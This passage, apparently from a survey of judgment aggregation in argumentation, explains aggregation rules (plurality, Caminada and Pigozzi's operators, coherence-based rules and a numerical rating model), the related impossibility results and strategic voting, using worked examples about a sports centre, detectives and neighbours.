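Awad and colleagues allow an aggregation rule to give no result for some profiles. Anonymity and non-dictatorship keep their usual form but apply only to profiles that have a result. An exhaustive domain, which they call universal domain, requires a result for every profile of complete labellings. Individual labellings must therefore be complete, a requirement that later researchers dropped. With three agents, the sports-centre debate has 9³ = 729 profiles of complete labellings, compared with 243³, or about 14 million, if agents could submit any labelling. The domain excludes profiles in which an agent rejects the centre but accepts neither objection, and Awad and colleagues suggest that a group can discard such a judgment. They regard completeness as the counterpart of logical consistency in List and Pettit's model.

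### Independence, anonymity and vote counts

Independence requires that the collective label of an argument depend only on the agents' labels for that argument. Awad and colleagues prove that a rule satisfies both independence and anonymity exactly when, for each argument x, there is a function I_x such that

collective label of x = I_x(number of in votes, number of out votes, number of undec votes).

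If the label of x depends only on the numbers of accept, reject and undecided votes on x, then reordering the agents doesn't change it, and neither does changing the votes on other arguments. Conversely, suppose the rule is anonymous and independent. By independence, the label of x depends only on the list of votes on x. If two such lists contain the same votes in a different order, reordering the agents turns a profile with the first list into a profile with the second, and by anonymity the label stays the same. The reordered profile must be in the domain, which an exhaustive domain guarantees. With three agents, there are 27 possible lists of votes on an argument but only ten possible sets of counts.

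The function can differ between arguments. A group could require a unanimous vote to accept argument c but accept argument a whenever more agents accept it than reject it. List and Pettit's stronger condition, systematicity, excludes this.

Awad and colleagues concede that independence is questionable here, because the attacks make the arguments depend on one another. One reason to want it is that it helps prevent manipulation. Rahwan and Tohmé consider agents who are satisfied only if the group adopts their labels on certain arguments. If the group gives each argument its most popular label, such agents never gain by misreporting, because voting for a different label cannot help their preferred label win.

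### The plurality rule

The argument-by-argument plurality rule gives each argument the label with the most votes. It is anonymous, because it only counts votes, but it doesn't have an exhaustive domain, because it returns no result when the leading labels are tied. In the sports-centre debate with three agents, it returns a result at 417 of the 729 profiles. Rahwan and Tohmé let the rule return an empty label at a tie and therefore list universal domain among the conditions it satisfies, whereas Awad and colleagues count the same ties as a violation of that condition.

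They also infer non-dictatorship from anonymity, but this fails for two agents. If the two disagree about any argument, there is a tie and the rule returns no result. Only profiles with a result count towards dictatorship, and in those both agents hold the same labelling, so each is a dictator. With three or more agents, any one of them can be outvoted, as long as the graph has at least two complete labellings.

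An easy repair is to label an argument *undec* whenever there is a tie, as Booth, Awad and Rahwan do in *Interval Methods for Judgment Aggregation in Argumentation* (2014). The domain is then exhaustive and the rule remains anonymous, so it has no dictator even in a group of two, unless the graph has only one complete labelling. The repair favours *undec* over the other labels, but some favouritism is unavoidable. Suppose that three detectives hold the three possible labellings of their murder case, so that the party argument has one vote for each label. Now suppose that one detective switches from *in* to *out*, another from *out* to *undec*, and the third from *undec* to *in*. The group still holds the same three labellings, so by anonymity the result stays the same. But a rule that treated the three labels alike would have to switch the label in its result in the same way, so its result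 could not stay the same.

The plurality rule has a more serious fault, which appears even without ties. Suppose three agents hold these opinions:

| | a (too noisy) | b (too expensive) | c (build the centre) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | in | out | out |
| Agent 2 | out | in | out |
| Agent 3 | out | out | in |
| Plurality | out | out | out |

Each agent gives a′ the opposite label to a, and b′ the opposite label to b, so all three labellings are complete. The collective labelling is not complete, because the group rejects c and both objections to it, and a complete labelling that rejects both objections must accept c. Awad and colleagues describe the failure as a variant of the doctrinal paradox. The votes are two to one on every argument, so no method of breaking ties would help. Of the 417 profiles at which three agents get a result in this debate, 30 lead to a labelling that is not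 complete.

The rule can also go wrong in other ways, for example by accepting c while leaving b undecided. Suppose that, of seven agents, three reject both objections, a and b, and accept c. Two others accept a, reject c and are undecided about b, and the last two are undecided about all three. The rule then accepts c, which has three votes for acceptance, two for rejection and two for undecided. It leaves b undecided by four votes to three.

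But plurality never accepts an argument together with one of its attackers. Suppose x attacks y and both are in. Everyone who accepts x must reject y, and everyone who accepts y must reject x. Writing in(x) and out(x) for the numbers of votes, this gives

in(x) ≤ out(y) < in(y) ≤ out(x) < in(x),

which is impossible. The strict inequalities hold because in beat out for both arguments. Voting on separate arguments thus preserves part of what makes the individual opinions reasonable, though not enough to justify every rejection.

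### The impossibility theorem

Rahwan and Tohmé showed that replacing plurality with another rule would not solve the problem in general. No rule that works for arbitrary graphs satisfies all of these conditions:

- Exhaustive domain.
- Anonymity.
- Systematicity: if each agent labels x at one profile as they label y at another, the collective label of x at the one equals that of y at the other.
- Unanimity: if all agents hold the same labelling, the rule returns it.
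- Collective rationality: the result is always a complete labelling.

Awad and colleagues use a graph of three arguments to prove this for any even number of agents. In the graph, a and b attack each other and both attack c.

1. At profile P, half the agents accept a and reject b and c, while the other half accept b and reject a and c. At profile P′, the two halves have exchanged labellings. An exhaustive domain contains both profiles.
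2. Each agent labels a at P as they label b at P′. By systematicity, the collective label of a at P equals that of b at P′. By anonymity the results at P and P′ are the same, so a and b have the same collective label at P.
3. Since a and b attack each other, they can have the same label in a complete labelling only if both are undec. Then c is undec as well.
4. But c must be out. If all agents held the labelling of the first half, c would be out by unanimity. The votes on c are the same at P, so by systematicity c is out there too.

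List and Pettit's theorem has no unanimity condition, but one is necessary here because a group with three labels can always choose undec. In this debate, a rule that labelled every argument undec at every profile would satisfy the other four conditions.

Step 1 relies on an even split, but Awad and colleagues show that excluding ties from the domain does not avoid the result for groups whose size is a multiple of three if the rule must also satisfy supportiveness. Supportiveness means that an argument never gets a label nobody voted for. The three opinions about the sports centre prove this for a group of three. Each of a, b and c has one vote for in and two for out, so by anonymity and systematicity all three get the same label. They can't all be in, because a and b attack c, and they can't all be out, because c would then have no accepted attacker. The only remaining label is undec, which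 supportiveness rules out because nobody voted for it.

Neither proof covers a group of five or seven, but adding objections extends the second proof to larger groups. Suppose c faces n − 1 objections, each with its own reply, and every agent except the last accepts a different objection. The last agent rejects all the objections and accepts c. Every objection, and c itself, then has one vote for in and n − 1 for out, and the same contradiction follows. The theorem therefore does not depend on the group size allowing ties, although a larger group needs a larger debate.

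### Restrictions that avoid the failure

Rahwan and Tohmé identify exactly which profiles lead to a complete labelling under plurality. There must be no ties, the group must reject an argument exactly when it accepts at least one of its attackers, and it must accept an argument exactly when it rejects all of its attackers. These conditions are correct but not much help, because they amount to requiring that the votes happen to produce a complete labelling. Rahwan and Tohmé note that one cannot reduce them to properties of each agent's opinion.

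Awad and colleagues look for restrictions that can be checked before the vote, starting with limits on which opinions agents may hold. A complete labelling is stable if it leaves no argument undecided. Admitting only stable labellings removes the failures that involve undecided arguments, but not the one in the table, where all three opinions are already stable. Requiring agents to accept as many arguments as possible, or to leave as few as possible undecided, doesn't remove it either. The only restriction of this kind that works admits just the grounded labelling, which is the complete labelling that accepts the fewest arguments. Every graph has exactly one grounded labelling, so all agents would have to hold the same opinion.

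Restricting the debate is more successful. If each argument has at most one attacker that can be undec, plurality always returns a complete labelling when there is no tie. This is easiest to see for an argument with a single attacker. Every agent who accepts the attacker rejects the argument, every agent who rejects the attacker accepts the argument, and the rest are undecided about both, so the argument has the same counts as its attacker with accept and reject swapped. The detectives' murder case meets this restriction. The sports-centre debate does not, because c has two attackers that can be undec, but it would if b did not attack c.

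Plurality is also safe if the graph falls into unconnected parts and, within each part, the label of one argument determines the labels of all the others. The group is then voting on one question per part. Both restrictions leave agents free to hold any complete labelling, so apart from ties the domain remains exhaustive for every debate that qualifies. But they exclude the not unusual case of a proposal that faces two separate objections, both still open.

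### The operators of Caminada and Pigozzi

A group that wants a complete labelling in every debate can give up independence instead. Caminada and Pigozzi (2009), in *On Judgment Aggregation in Abstract Argumentation*, had already designed three operators that do so. They worried more about members having to publicly defend a decision they disagree with than about inconsistency. Under their operators, the group never accepts an argument that some member rejects and never rejects one that some member accepts.

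The sceptical operator first labels an argument in if every agent accepts it, out if every agent rejects it, and undec otherwise. It then withdraws any in or out label that lacks support. An argument labelled in becomes undec unless all its attackers are out, and an argument labelled out becomes undec unless some attacker is in. Each withdrawal can remove the support for another label, so the operator continues until every remaining in or out label has support. Caminada and Pigozzi prove that the order of the withdrawals does not affect the result.

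The credulous operator has a more permissive first stage, which labels an argument as in if at least one agent accepts it and none rejects it, and as out if at least one agent rejects it and none accepts it. It then withdraws labels in the same way. The super-credulous operator adds a third stage, which relabels an undecided argument as in if all its attackers are out, and as out if at least one attacker is in, and repeats this until no such argument is left.

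The operators give different results when some agents are undecided. Suppose agent 1 is convinced that the noise is not a problem but has no view on the cost, while agent 2 is convinced about the cost but not about the noise:

| | a | a′ | b | b′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | out | in | undec | undec | undec |
| Agent 2 | undec | undec | out | in | undec |
| Sceptical | undec | undec | undec | undec | undec |
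| Credulous | out | in | out | in | undec |
| Super-credulous | out | in | out | in | in |

The credulous result is not a complete labelling, because both attackers of c are out but c is still undec. The super-credulous operator corrects this by accepting the sports centre. Neither agent accepted or objected to it, but each supplied the answer to one of the objections. If every agent's opinion is a complete labelling, the sceptical and super-credulous results are too.

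All three operators have an exhaustive domain, meaning that they return a result for every profile of complete labellings. No ties can arise because the operators do not compare numbers of votes. They are also anonymous, because Caminada and Pigozzi treat a profile as a set of labellings, without recording who holds each opinion or how many people do. Ninety-nine agents who accept the argument a and one who rejects it therefore get the same result as one agent on each side. Non-dictatorship follows from anonymity if there are at least two agents and at least two complete labellings.

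One agent can still determine the outcome. Caminada and Pigozzi imagine a faculty meeting with a cautious member, Martin, and a bolder one, Gabriella, who shares all of Martin's firm opinions and has some of her own. Gabriella's attendance makes no difference to the result under the sceptical operator, and Martin's makes no difference under the other two. If an agent is undecided about all five arguments in the sports-centre debate, the sceptical result is completely undecided, whatever the others think. Such an agent is not a dictator, because anyone in the group could do the same and nobody can force an acceptance. Caminada and Pigozzi report a related theorem by Peter Gärdenfors on judgments with abstentions. On a sufficiently rich agenda, a rule that is independent and respects unanimity on each proposition must be an oligarchy, in which the group accepts a proposition exactly when all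 members of some fixed subgroup do. A dictatorship is an oligarchy whose subgroup has one member, while anonymity requires the subgroup to be the whole group.

### Agreement for different reasons

All three operators can also overturn a unanimous judgment. Suppose one argument places a murder suspect in Leeds and another places him in York. These attack each other, and both attack the argument that he was at the crime scene in London, which attacks the presumption of innocence. One detective believes the Leeds alibi and the other the York alibi, so both reject the London argument and presume him innocent. After the first stage, the London argument is out and the presumption of innocence is in, but both alibis are undec. The London argument then has no accepted attacker, so it becomes undec, and so does the presumption of innocence.

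*A Dialectical Approach for Argument-Based Judgment Aggregation* (Caminada and Booth, 2016) recasts the sceptical operator as a public discussion that the agents can interrupt. For example, a speaker claims that everyone accepts the suspect's innocence, and an opponent asks why everyone rejects the London argument. The speaker has to cite one of the alibis, and the detective who disbelieves it objects.

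This violates independence. If both detectives believed the Leeds alibi, the group would presume the suspect innocent, although the votes on his innocence would be the same. All three operators still satisfy unanimity as the impossibility theorem defines it, because they return any complete labelling that every agent holds, but they may not preserve agreement on a single argument.

Caminada and Pigozzi defend the loss by appealing to the philosopher John Horty, who regards a conclusion as less secure if different points of view support it with different arguments. This is unpersuasive if the suspect must have been in either Leeds or York, because he is then innocent whichever detective is right. It is more persuasive if each detective has good evidence against the other's witness, because both alibis may then be false and the group has reason to hesitate. The graph records only that the alibis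 conflict, so a rule that uses only the graph and the labels gives the same result in both cases.

Majorities can have more influence than these operators allow. Booth and colleagues define a family of rules that give each argument whichever of the labels in and out has more votes, provided the two vote counts are on a fixed list of sufficient victories. Otherwise, the argument is labelled undec. With four agents, the first stage of the sceptical operator accepts only four votes to none, whereas plurality also accepts three to none, three to one, and two to one with one agent undecided. All rules in the family are anonymous and have an exhaustive domain, but in general their results are not complete. Booth and colleagues make them complete by adding the withdrawal and extension stages of the super-credulous operator. The resulting rules lose independence but satisfy a weaker form of it, in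 which an argument's label can depend only on the votes on that argument and on the arguments that attack it, directly or through a chain of attacks.

In the profile where plurality failed, the three agents disagree about every argument, so all of Caminada and Pigozzi's operators leave the whole debate undecided. Plurality with the added stages first rejects c and both objections to it. It then withdraws the rejection of c, because c has no accepted attacker, and accepts c because both its attackers are rejected. The result is complete and matches agent 3's opinion, although agent 3 is not a dictator. The group builds the sports centre even though two of its three members oppose it, just as a court that votes on the premises can hold a defendant liable when two of its three judges would not.

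## Admitting inconsistent opinions, 2018 to 2019

The rules for labels described so far take only complete labellings, so a group may have to discard the opinion of anyone who accepts both a proposal and an objection to it. Ganzer-Ripoll, Criado and colleagues (2018) dropped this requirement in *Combining Social Choice Theory and Argumentation*. They had in mind online platforms such as Decidim Barcelona and Better Reykjavík, where residents propose policies and argue about them, and they assumed that people in such debates often contradict themselves. Agents may therefore submit any labelling, and the rule has to combine these labellings into a reasonable collective one.

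### Attack and defence around a target

The attack graphs of the previous section can represent support for an argument only as an attack on one of its attackers. A target-oriented discussion framework instead has two kinds of link, attack and defence, and one argument is the target. No argument may both attack and defend the same argument. An argument b is a descendant of a if a chain of links leads from b to a. No argument may be its own descendant, and every argument except the target must be a descendant of the target. The graph therefore has no cycles, and the target attacks and defends nothing. A debate takes this form if somebody states the target first and each new argument attacks or defends earlier ones.

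In the paper's example, three neighbours discuss a norm N, that they should take fixed turns at 6 a.m. to clear leaves from the street. They put forward three arguments:

- a₁, that the schedule is too rigid, attacks N.
- a₂, that 6 a.m. is too early, attacks N and also defends a₁.
- a₃, that the norm distributes the task fairly, defends N.

Alan loves to sleep late, Bart is used to early mornings, and Cathy is keen on routines but likes to get up at seven. They label the arguments as follows:

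| | N | a₁ (too rigid) | a₂ (too early) | a₃ (fair) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alan | out | in | in | in |
| Bart | in | out | out | in |
| Cathy | in | out | in | in |

The neighbours could not disagree if their opinions had to be complete labellings. Nothing attacks a₁, a₂ or a₃, so a complete labelling must accept all three and reject N, which is Alan's opinion. Every graph without cycles has only one complete labelling, because arguments without attackers must be in and their labels determine all the others in turn. The detectives and the sports-centre debaters could disagree only because some of their arguments attacked each other.

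### The wider domain

Ganzer-Ripoll and colleagues define an exhaustive domain as the set of all profiles of labellings, complete or not. The general definition D = Xⁿ still applies, but X is now the set of all labellings. The neighbours' debate has 3⁴ = 81 labellings, so it has 81³ = 531,441 profiles. Under the universal domain of Awad and colleagues, a rule for this debate would need to handle only one profile, in which all three neighbours agree with Alan.

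The wider domain also ensures that anonymity implies non-dictatorship whenever there are at least two agents. The argument for this implication requires two different opinions in X, but some debates have only one complete labelling. In the wider domain, even a debate containing only its target has three labellings.

Here, the label undec can express doubt or stand for a missing answer. In one French online consultation on biodiversity, 9,334 participants cast 51,516 votes on 355 articles and 1,126 arguments, an average of between five and six per participant. A rule that required everyone to label every article and argument would have had almost no usable opinions.

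### Coherence

For a collective labelling to count as reasonable, Ganzer-Ripoll and colleagues require coherence instead of completeness. Coherence compares the label of an argument (the direct opinion) with the labels of its attackers and defenders (the indirect opinion). Given a labelling L, they define the positive and negative support of an argument a as

Pro(a) = number of accepted defenders + number of rejected attackers,

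Con(a) = number of accepted attackers + number of rejected defenders.

L is coherent if every argument a that has at least one attacker or defender satisfies two conditions:

- If L(a) = in, then Pro(a) ≥ Con(a).
- If L(a) = out, then Pro(a) ≤ Con(a).

An undecided argument can have any level of support. Alan rejects N with one point in its favour and two against, and Bart accepts it with three in its favour and none against, so both are coherent. Cathy's label for N is also coherent, with two points in favour and one against. But she rejects a₁ while accepting a₂, the only defender of a₁, so her labelling as a whole is incoherent.

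Cathy may not have contradicted herself, since someone can like a fixed schedule and dislike the hour. The apparent contradiction comes from the link by which a₂ defends a₁, which she may not accept and cannot reject. Ganzer Ripoll (2021), in *Collective reasoning on multi-agent debates*, describes a similar problem with a fourth neighbour, Diana. She works eight hours a day, twice as long as Alan, and thinks that those with more free time should do more of the cleaning. For her, the equal distribution of the task is a reason against the norm. If she accepts a₃, however, her label counts in favour of N, because all agents share the same links. An exhaustive domain in this framework thus covers every labelling of the arguments, but not every opinion about how they bear on one another. This is a good reason not to exclude incoherent labellings, since the graph may be at fault.

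Ganzer-Ripoll and colleagues call coherence a relaxed variant of completeness, though neither condition implies the other. Coherence lets an agent accept both an argument and its attacker if other reasons make up for the attack, which completeness forbids. But a complete labelling can also be incoherent. Suppose a proposal faces three objections, and accepted arguments refute two of them while the third stands. A complete labelling must reject the proposal, because one accepted attacker is enough. Coherence weighs pros against cons, so it forbids rejecting the proposal, because the two rejected attackers outnumber the accepted one.

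The coherent-domain condition requires a rule to return a result for at least every profile of coherent labellings. In the neighbours' debate, 47 of the 81 labellings are coherent, so there are 47³ = 103,823 such profiles. Any rule with an exhaustive domain satisfies this condition, but a rule could satisfy it and still return no result for the three neighbours, because Cathy's labelling is not coherent.

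Coherence also has a graded version, c-coherence, where c is a whole number. It requires Pro(a) > Con(a) + c for an accepted argument, Con(a) > Pro(a) + c for a rejected one, and a difference of at most c for an undecided one. The case c = 0 is stricter than the coherence defined above, although Ganzer-Ripoll and colleagues describe the two as the same. If Pro(a) = Con(a), a coherent labelling may accept a, but a 0-coherent one may not, because its inequalities are strict. 0-coherence also requires an undecided argument to have equal support on both sides. Ganzer Ripoll later corrected the claim and proved that 0-coherence implies coherence but not the reverse. Only nine of the 47 coherent labellings in the neighbours' debate are 0-coherent, because under 0-coherence the labels of a₂ and a₃ determine the other two.

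### Four aggregation rules

All four rules compare the number of agents who accept an argument with the number who reject it. Three of them also use Pro and Con, calculated from the collective labels of the argument's attackers and defenders.

- **Majority** labels an argument in if more agents accept than reject it, out if more reject than accept it, and undec if the numbers are equal.
- **Opinion first** does the same, but resolves a tie by comparing Pro and Con. If these are equal too, the label is undec.
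- **Support first** compares Pro and Con and looks at the agents' votes on the argument itself only if these are equal. If the votes are tied as well, the label is undec.
- **Balanced** gives the direct opinion a score of 1, 0 or −1, depending on whether acceptances exceed, equal or fall short of rejections, and scores the indirect opinion in the same way by comparing Pro and Con. The label is in if the sum is positive, out if it is negative and undec if it is zero.

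Unlike the plurality rule of Awad and colleagues, none of these rules counts undecided votes. The majority rule therefore accepts an argument that has one acceptance and 99 undecided votes. This makes sense if the 99 never read the argument, but is harder to defend if they read it and remained in doubt.

For the neighbours, the rules give these results:

| | N | a₁ (too rigid) | a₂ (too early) | a₃ (fair) |
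|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | in | out | in | in |
| Opinion first | in | out | in | in |
| Balanced | in | undec | in | in |
| Support first | out | in | in | in |

Majority accepts N and a₂ by two votes to one, accepts a₃ unanimously, and rejects a₁ by two votes to one. Opinion first gives the same result because there are no ties.

Support first begins with a₂ and a₃. They have no attackers or defenders, so the votes decide, and both are in. Accepting a₂ counts in favour of a₁, so a₁ is in, although two of the three neighbours reject it. N now has one accepted defender and two accepted attackers, so it is out.

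The balanced rule also accepts a₂ and a₃. For a₁, the votes score −1 and the support scores 1, so the rule labels it undec. N then has one accepted defender, one accepted attacker and one undecided attacker. Its support scores 0, and the rule accepts N because a majority favours it.

The same votes therefore lead to opposite decisions under rules that all satisfy anonymity, non-dictatorship and exhaustive domain. This happens because a₂ affects N twice, once directly and once through a₁. The support first rule counts both effects in full, but under the balanced rule the votes against a₁ cancel the indirect effect.

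The majority and opinion-first functions return Cathy's labelling, the support-first function returns Alan's, and the balanced function returns a labelling that matches nobody's opinion. Neither Cathy nor Alan is a dictator, because the functions' results differ from their opinions at other profiles.

### Why all four rules satisfy the three conditions

The rules satisfy exhaustive domain because they give every argument a collective label for any combination of individual labellings. Each rule compares two whole numbers and specifies what to do in each of the three possible outcomes. Majority needs only the votes, but the other rules also need the collective labels of an argument's attackers and defenders, which may depend on other labels. Because the graph is finite and has no cycles, one can start with the arguments that have no descendants and work upwards until every argument has a label.

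This could fail with cycles. If two arguments attacked each other, support first would allow either one to be in and the other out, and its definition would not determine which.

For anonymity, let P′ be a profile obtained from P by reassigning the labellings among the agents.

1. Each argument has the same number of acceptances at P′ as at P, and the same number of rejections.
2. An argument without descendants has no support on either side. Its label depends only on these two numbers, so it is the same at both profiles.
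3. Now take an argument whose attackers and defenders all have the same collective labels at P′ as at P. Its Pro and Con are then the same too, and so are its votes, so the rule gives it the same label.
4. Applying step 3 repeatedly, from the bottom of the graph upwards, eventually covers every argument, including the target.

Non-dictatorship follows if there are at least two agents. With only one, the majority rule returns that agent's labelling, but the other three rules can give a different one. For example, if the agent is undecided about N but accepts N's only attacker, all three reject N.

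Following the order used in the proof is also an efficient way to compute the result. Once the votes have been counted, it takes time proportional to the number of arguments and links. Ganzer-Ripoll and colleagues tested the balanced rule on artificial debates with random, often incoherent labels. The computation took a few seconds with 500 arguments and 10,000 participants.

### Two opposed agents

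Besides letting people skip questions, the undecided label is needed for a rule with an exhaustive domain to be both anonymous and even-handed between acceptance and rejection. Suppose a debate consists only of its target, which agent 1 accepts and agent 2 rejects. Reversing both votes has the same effect as exchanging the agents, as in the first step of May's proof, so an anonymous and even-handed rule cannot return in or out and must return undec.

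The argument extends to larger debates, because reversing every label swaps Pro and Con. All four rules then reverse their results, so if two agents hold opposite labellings, the collective label of every argument is undec. A group that insisted on a yes or no would have to leave some profiles without a result, let a particular agent break ties, or favour one answer, such as the status quo.

Two agents who disagree about the target can still reach a decision if they agree about something else. If Alan and Bart were the only neighbours, the majority rule would leave N undecided. The other three rules would accept N, because the two agree that the distribution is fair and their votes on the other two arguments cancel out.

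Labelling a tie undecided may give the group a label that no agent chose, which violates supportiveness. It also violates monotonicity, the condition that a collective label should not change when more agents adopt it. Suppose one agent accepts an argument without descendants, another rejects it, and the result is undec. If the second agent then adopts the group's label, undec, there is one acceptance and no rejection, so the collective label changes to in.

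### The price of coherence

Ganzer-Ripoll and colleagues regard collective coherence, the condition that the result is always coherent, as the most important property of a rule. Their comparison uses several other conditions:

- Direct unanimity: if all agents give an argument the same label, so does the group.
- Endorsed unanimity: if every agent accepts all defenders and rejects all attackers of an argument, the group accepts it, and in the opposite case the group rejects it.
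- Binary monotonicity: if the group accepts an argument and more agents come to accept it, the group still accepts it, and likewise for rejection.
- Binary familiar monotonicity: the same, provided that those agents keep their labels for the argument's descendants.

| | Majority | Opinion first | Balanced | Support first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive domain | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Anonymity and non-dictatorship | yes | yes | yes | yes |
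| Collective coherence | no | no | yes | yes |
| Direct unanimity | yes | only for in and out | no | no |
| Endorsed unanimity | if opinions are 0-coherent | if opinions are coherent | if opinions are 0-coherent | no |
| Binary monotonicity | yes | yes | no | no |
| Binary familiar monotonicity | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Independence | yes | no | no | no |

One entry differs from the published comparison, which lists opinion first as satisfying direct unanimity, without qualification. If all agents are undecided about an argument but accept its only attacker, the votes tie at zero and the rule rejects the argument. Ganzer-Ripoll and colleagues use the same case elsewhere to show that the rule violates independence.

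The balanced rule and support first are coherent because neither ever accepts an argument with more negative than positive support, or rejects one with more positive than negative support. But they do not guarantee 0-coherence. In the neighbours example, the balanced rule accepts N, which has equal positive and negative support, and leaves a₁ undecided although its only defender is accepted. If coherence and 0-coherence were the same, the balanced rule would therefore fail coherence, its most important test, on the paper's own example.

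Coherence and direct unanimity cannot both hold on an exhaustive domain. If everyone accepts an argument and its only attacker, direct unanimity requires the group to accept both, which is incoherent. Ganzer-Ripoll and colleagues would rather give up unanimity in such cases. They give the example of a group whose members all want both to cut taxes and to balance the budget, and they prefer a rule that rejects one of the two.

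This defence does not cover every failure. Suppose a target has five defenders and no attackers. Three agents accept the target and the first two defenders, and each accepts a different one of the remaining three. Every agent then has three reasons in favour and two against, so all three opinions are coherent, and even 0-coherent. But the remaining three defenders each lose by two votes to one, so the collective support is two in favour and three against. Although everyone accepts the target, the balanced rule leaves it undecided and the support first rule rejects it. The contradiction comes from combining the opinions, as in the doctrinal paradox.

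Monotonicity holds only in a weaker form because agents can change several labels at once. Suppose b attacks a and everyone accepts both. The support-first rule accepts b and therefore rejects a. If everyone then switches to rejecting both, the rejection of b counts in favour of a, so the rule accepts a even though every agent now rejects it. The "familiar" version of the condition excludes this case by holding the labels of descendants fixed.

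Ganzer-Ripoll and colleagues conclude that a rule must give indirect opinion at least as much weight as direct opinion to ensure coherence, and that the balanced rule offers the best compromise. The comparison of four rules does not establish the first claim. A rule that follows the majority on every argument, but changes the label to undec whenever the collective support favours the opposite label, always gives a coherent result. It also satisfies the three conditions for the same reasons as the others. Yet it gives indirect opinion less weight than direct opinion, because indirect opinion can only block a decision. This rule differs from the balanced rule only when the votes on an argument are tied, so the case for the balanced rule depends on how much a group minds indecision.

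### The dispute over independence

Three of the four rules violate independence, which Ganzer-Ripoll and colleagues do not consider a loss. Their main reason is that the links exist to show how arguments bear on one another, so a rule should use them. Awad and colleagues had conceded this point but kept independence to protect against strategic voting. Ganzer-Ripoll and colleagues add that other researchers find the condition implausible, and that it leads to dictatorship when combined with mild further conditions. The further conditions are needed for that result, since majority satisfies independence and avoids dictatorship by allowing incoherent results.

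They also present their rules as the first to abandon independence in debates among several agents, but Caminada and Pigozzi's operators had already done so in 2009. Those operators withdraw collective labels that lack support, whereas the support first and balanced rules can put the support for an argument above the votes on it.

The drawback is that agents can influence the decision on one argument by misreporting their views on another. Cathy wants the norm N, but the support-first rule rejects it. If she leaves a₂ blank, the votes on it are tied and it becomes undec. Then a₁ has no support either way, so the votes on a₁ decide, and a₁ is out. N now has two points in its favour and none against, so the rule accepts it. Cathy does not have to lie, because the framework treats a missing answer as undecided. Under the majority rule, changing her answer on a₂ could not affect N.

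In *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation* (2007), Dietrich and List distinguish such opportunities for manipulation, which depend only on the rule, from incentives, which depend on what the agents want. They study yes-or-no judgments. In this setting, a rule with a universal domain offers no opportunities for manipulation exactly when it is independent and monotonic. In their example, a committee grants tenure if and only if a candidate is good at both teaching and research, and its three members are split as the three judges were over contract and breach. If the committee votes on the premises, the member who thinks the candidate is good only at teaching can block tenure by pretending that the teaching is bad too.

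A member who cares only about the committee's judgments on teaching and research has no reason to pretend. Cathy might also mind pretending, since she would have to give up the group's agreement that 6 a.m. is too early. But if committee members care only about tenure, Dietrich and List show that voting on the premises and voting directly on tenure lead to the same decision in equilibrium. Support first resembles a vote on the premises, since the labels at the bottom of the graph largely determine the rest. It may therefore lose much of its distinctive effect among people who care only about the target and can predict one another's votes.

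Keeping independence would not entirely prevent strategic voting. Suppose one agent accepts an argument and another is honestly undecided. Majority rule accepts the argument, but the second agent can obtain the label undec by voting against it, because majority rule, though independent, is not fully monotonic. For yes-or-no judgments, Dietrich and List prove that on many agendas, including the tenure case, a rule with a universal domain and consistent, complete results can exclude manipulation only if it is a dictatorship or violates another mild condition. A group that wants a reasoned collective view without a dictator may have to accept some strategic voting whether or not it keeps independence, which makes independence less valuable as a protection.

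## From labels to numbers, 2020 to 2023

The label-based rules for debates around a target accept opinions that contradict themselves, but they still require every agent to take the links as given. Diana could not express her view that equal shares of the leaf-clearing were a reason against the norm. Ganzer and colleagues removed this restriction in a 2020 preprint, published in a journal in 2023. In their relational reasoning model, agents give numerical ratings to both the statements and the links. The definitions of the three conditions hardly change, but an exhaustive domain is harder to achieve, and one of the proposed rules does not quite satisfy it.

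### Ratings for statements and links

In this model, a link leads from one or more statements to a single statement that someone thinks follows from them. A chain of links must lead from the target to every other statement, and the links again cannot form cycles.

An opinion consists of a valuation function v, which rates each statement from −1 to 1, and an acceptance function w, which rates each link from 0 to 1. v(s) measures how desirable the agent finds what statement s describes, not whether the agent thinks s is true. w(r) measures how plausible the agent finds the reasoning behind link r.

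The links have no sign, so each agent decides whether a consequence counts for or against the target by valuing it positively or negatively. In a graph of attacks and defences, whoever adds a link makes that decision for everyone. Diana can fully accept that the norm would divide the work equally but give equal division a negative value, so that it counts against the norm. Cathy, who agreed that 6 a.m. was too early but did not find the schedule too rigid, can rate the link between the two at 0.

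Ganzer and colleagues defend the ban on cycles. They argue that circular reasoning is generally a fallacy because its premises need as much support as its conclusion. This is true of proofs, but the links in their example are mostly causal. New businesses may reduce crime, and less crime may attract more businesses. The model cannot represent this feedback, even though it involves no fallacy.

### Estimates and coherence

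These are the three neighbours' full opinions on the sports centre, with the average for each element:

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building the sports centre | 0.9 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.03 |
| Loss of historical character | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.33 |
| More affluent residents | 0.7 | 1 | −0.8 | 0.30 |
| New business | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Less crime | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
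| Higher property values | −1 | 1 | −1 | −0.33 |
| Link: centre to historical character (general) | 0.2 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| Link: centre to historical character (listed building) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.57 |
| Link: centre to residents | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Link: centre to business | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.93 |
| Link: residents and business to less crime | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.77 |
| Link: less crime to property values | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.83 |

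Coherence again compares the direct opinion on a statement with the indirect opinion. Let r₁, …, r_k be the links that start from s, and t₁, …, t_k the statements to which they lead. The indirect opinion yields an estimate of how the agent should value s:

e(s) = [w(r₁)v(t₁) + … + w(r_k)v(t_k)] / [w(r₁) + … + w(r_k)].

If no link starts from s, or if the agent rates all such links at 0, the estimate is the agent's own value, e(s) = v(s). Agent 1 is neutral about the historical character, so only the residents (0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07) and the new business (1) add to the numerator for the sports centre. The four link ratings sum to 1.8, so the estimate is 1.07/1.8, or about 0.59. The same calculation gives −0.26 for agent 2 and −0.11 for agent 3.

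A link's rating matters only in comparison with the other links from the same statement. If there is just one link, its rating cancels out, so an agent who accepts the reasoning to degree 0.01 gets the same estimate as one who accepts it fully. The average can also change because of a consequence the agent is indifferent to, though one might expect it to have no effect. Agent 1 does not care about the historical character of the neighbourhood, yet the two links to it lower the estimate for the centre from 0.97 to 0.59.

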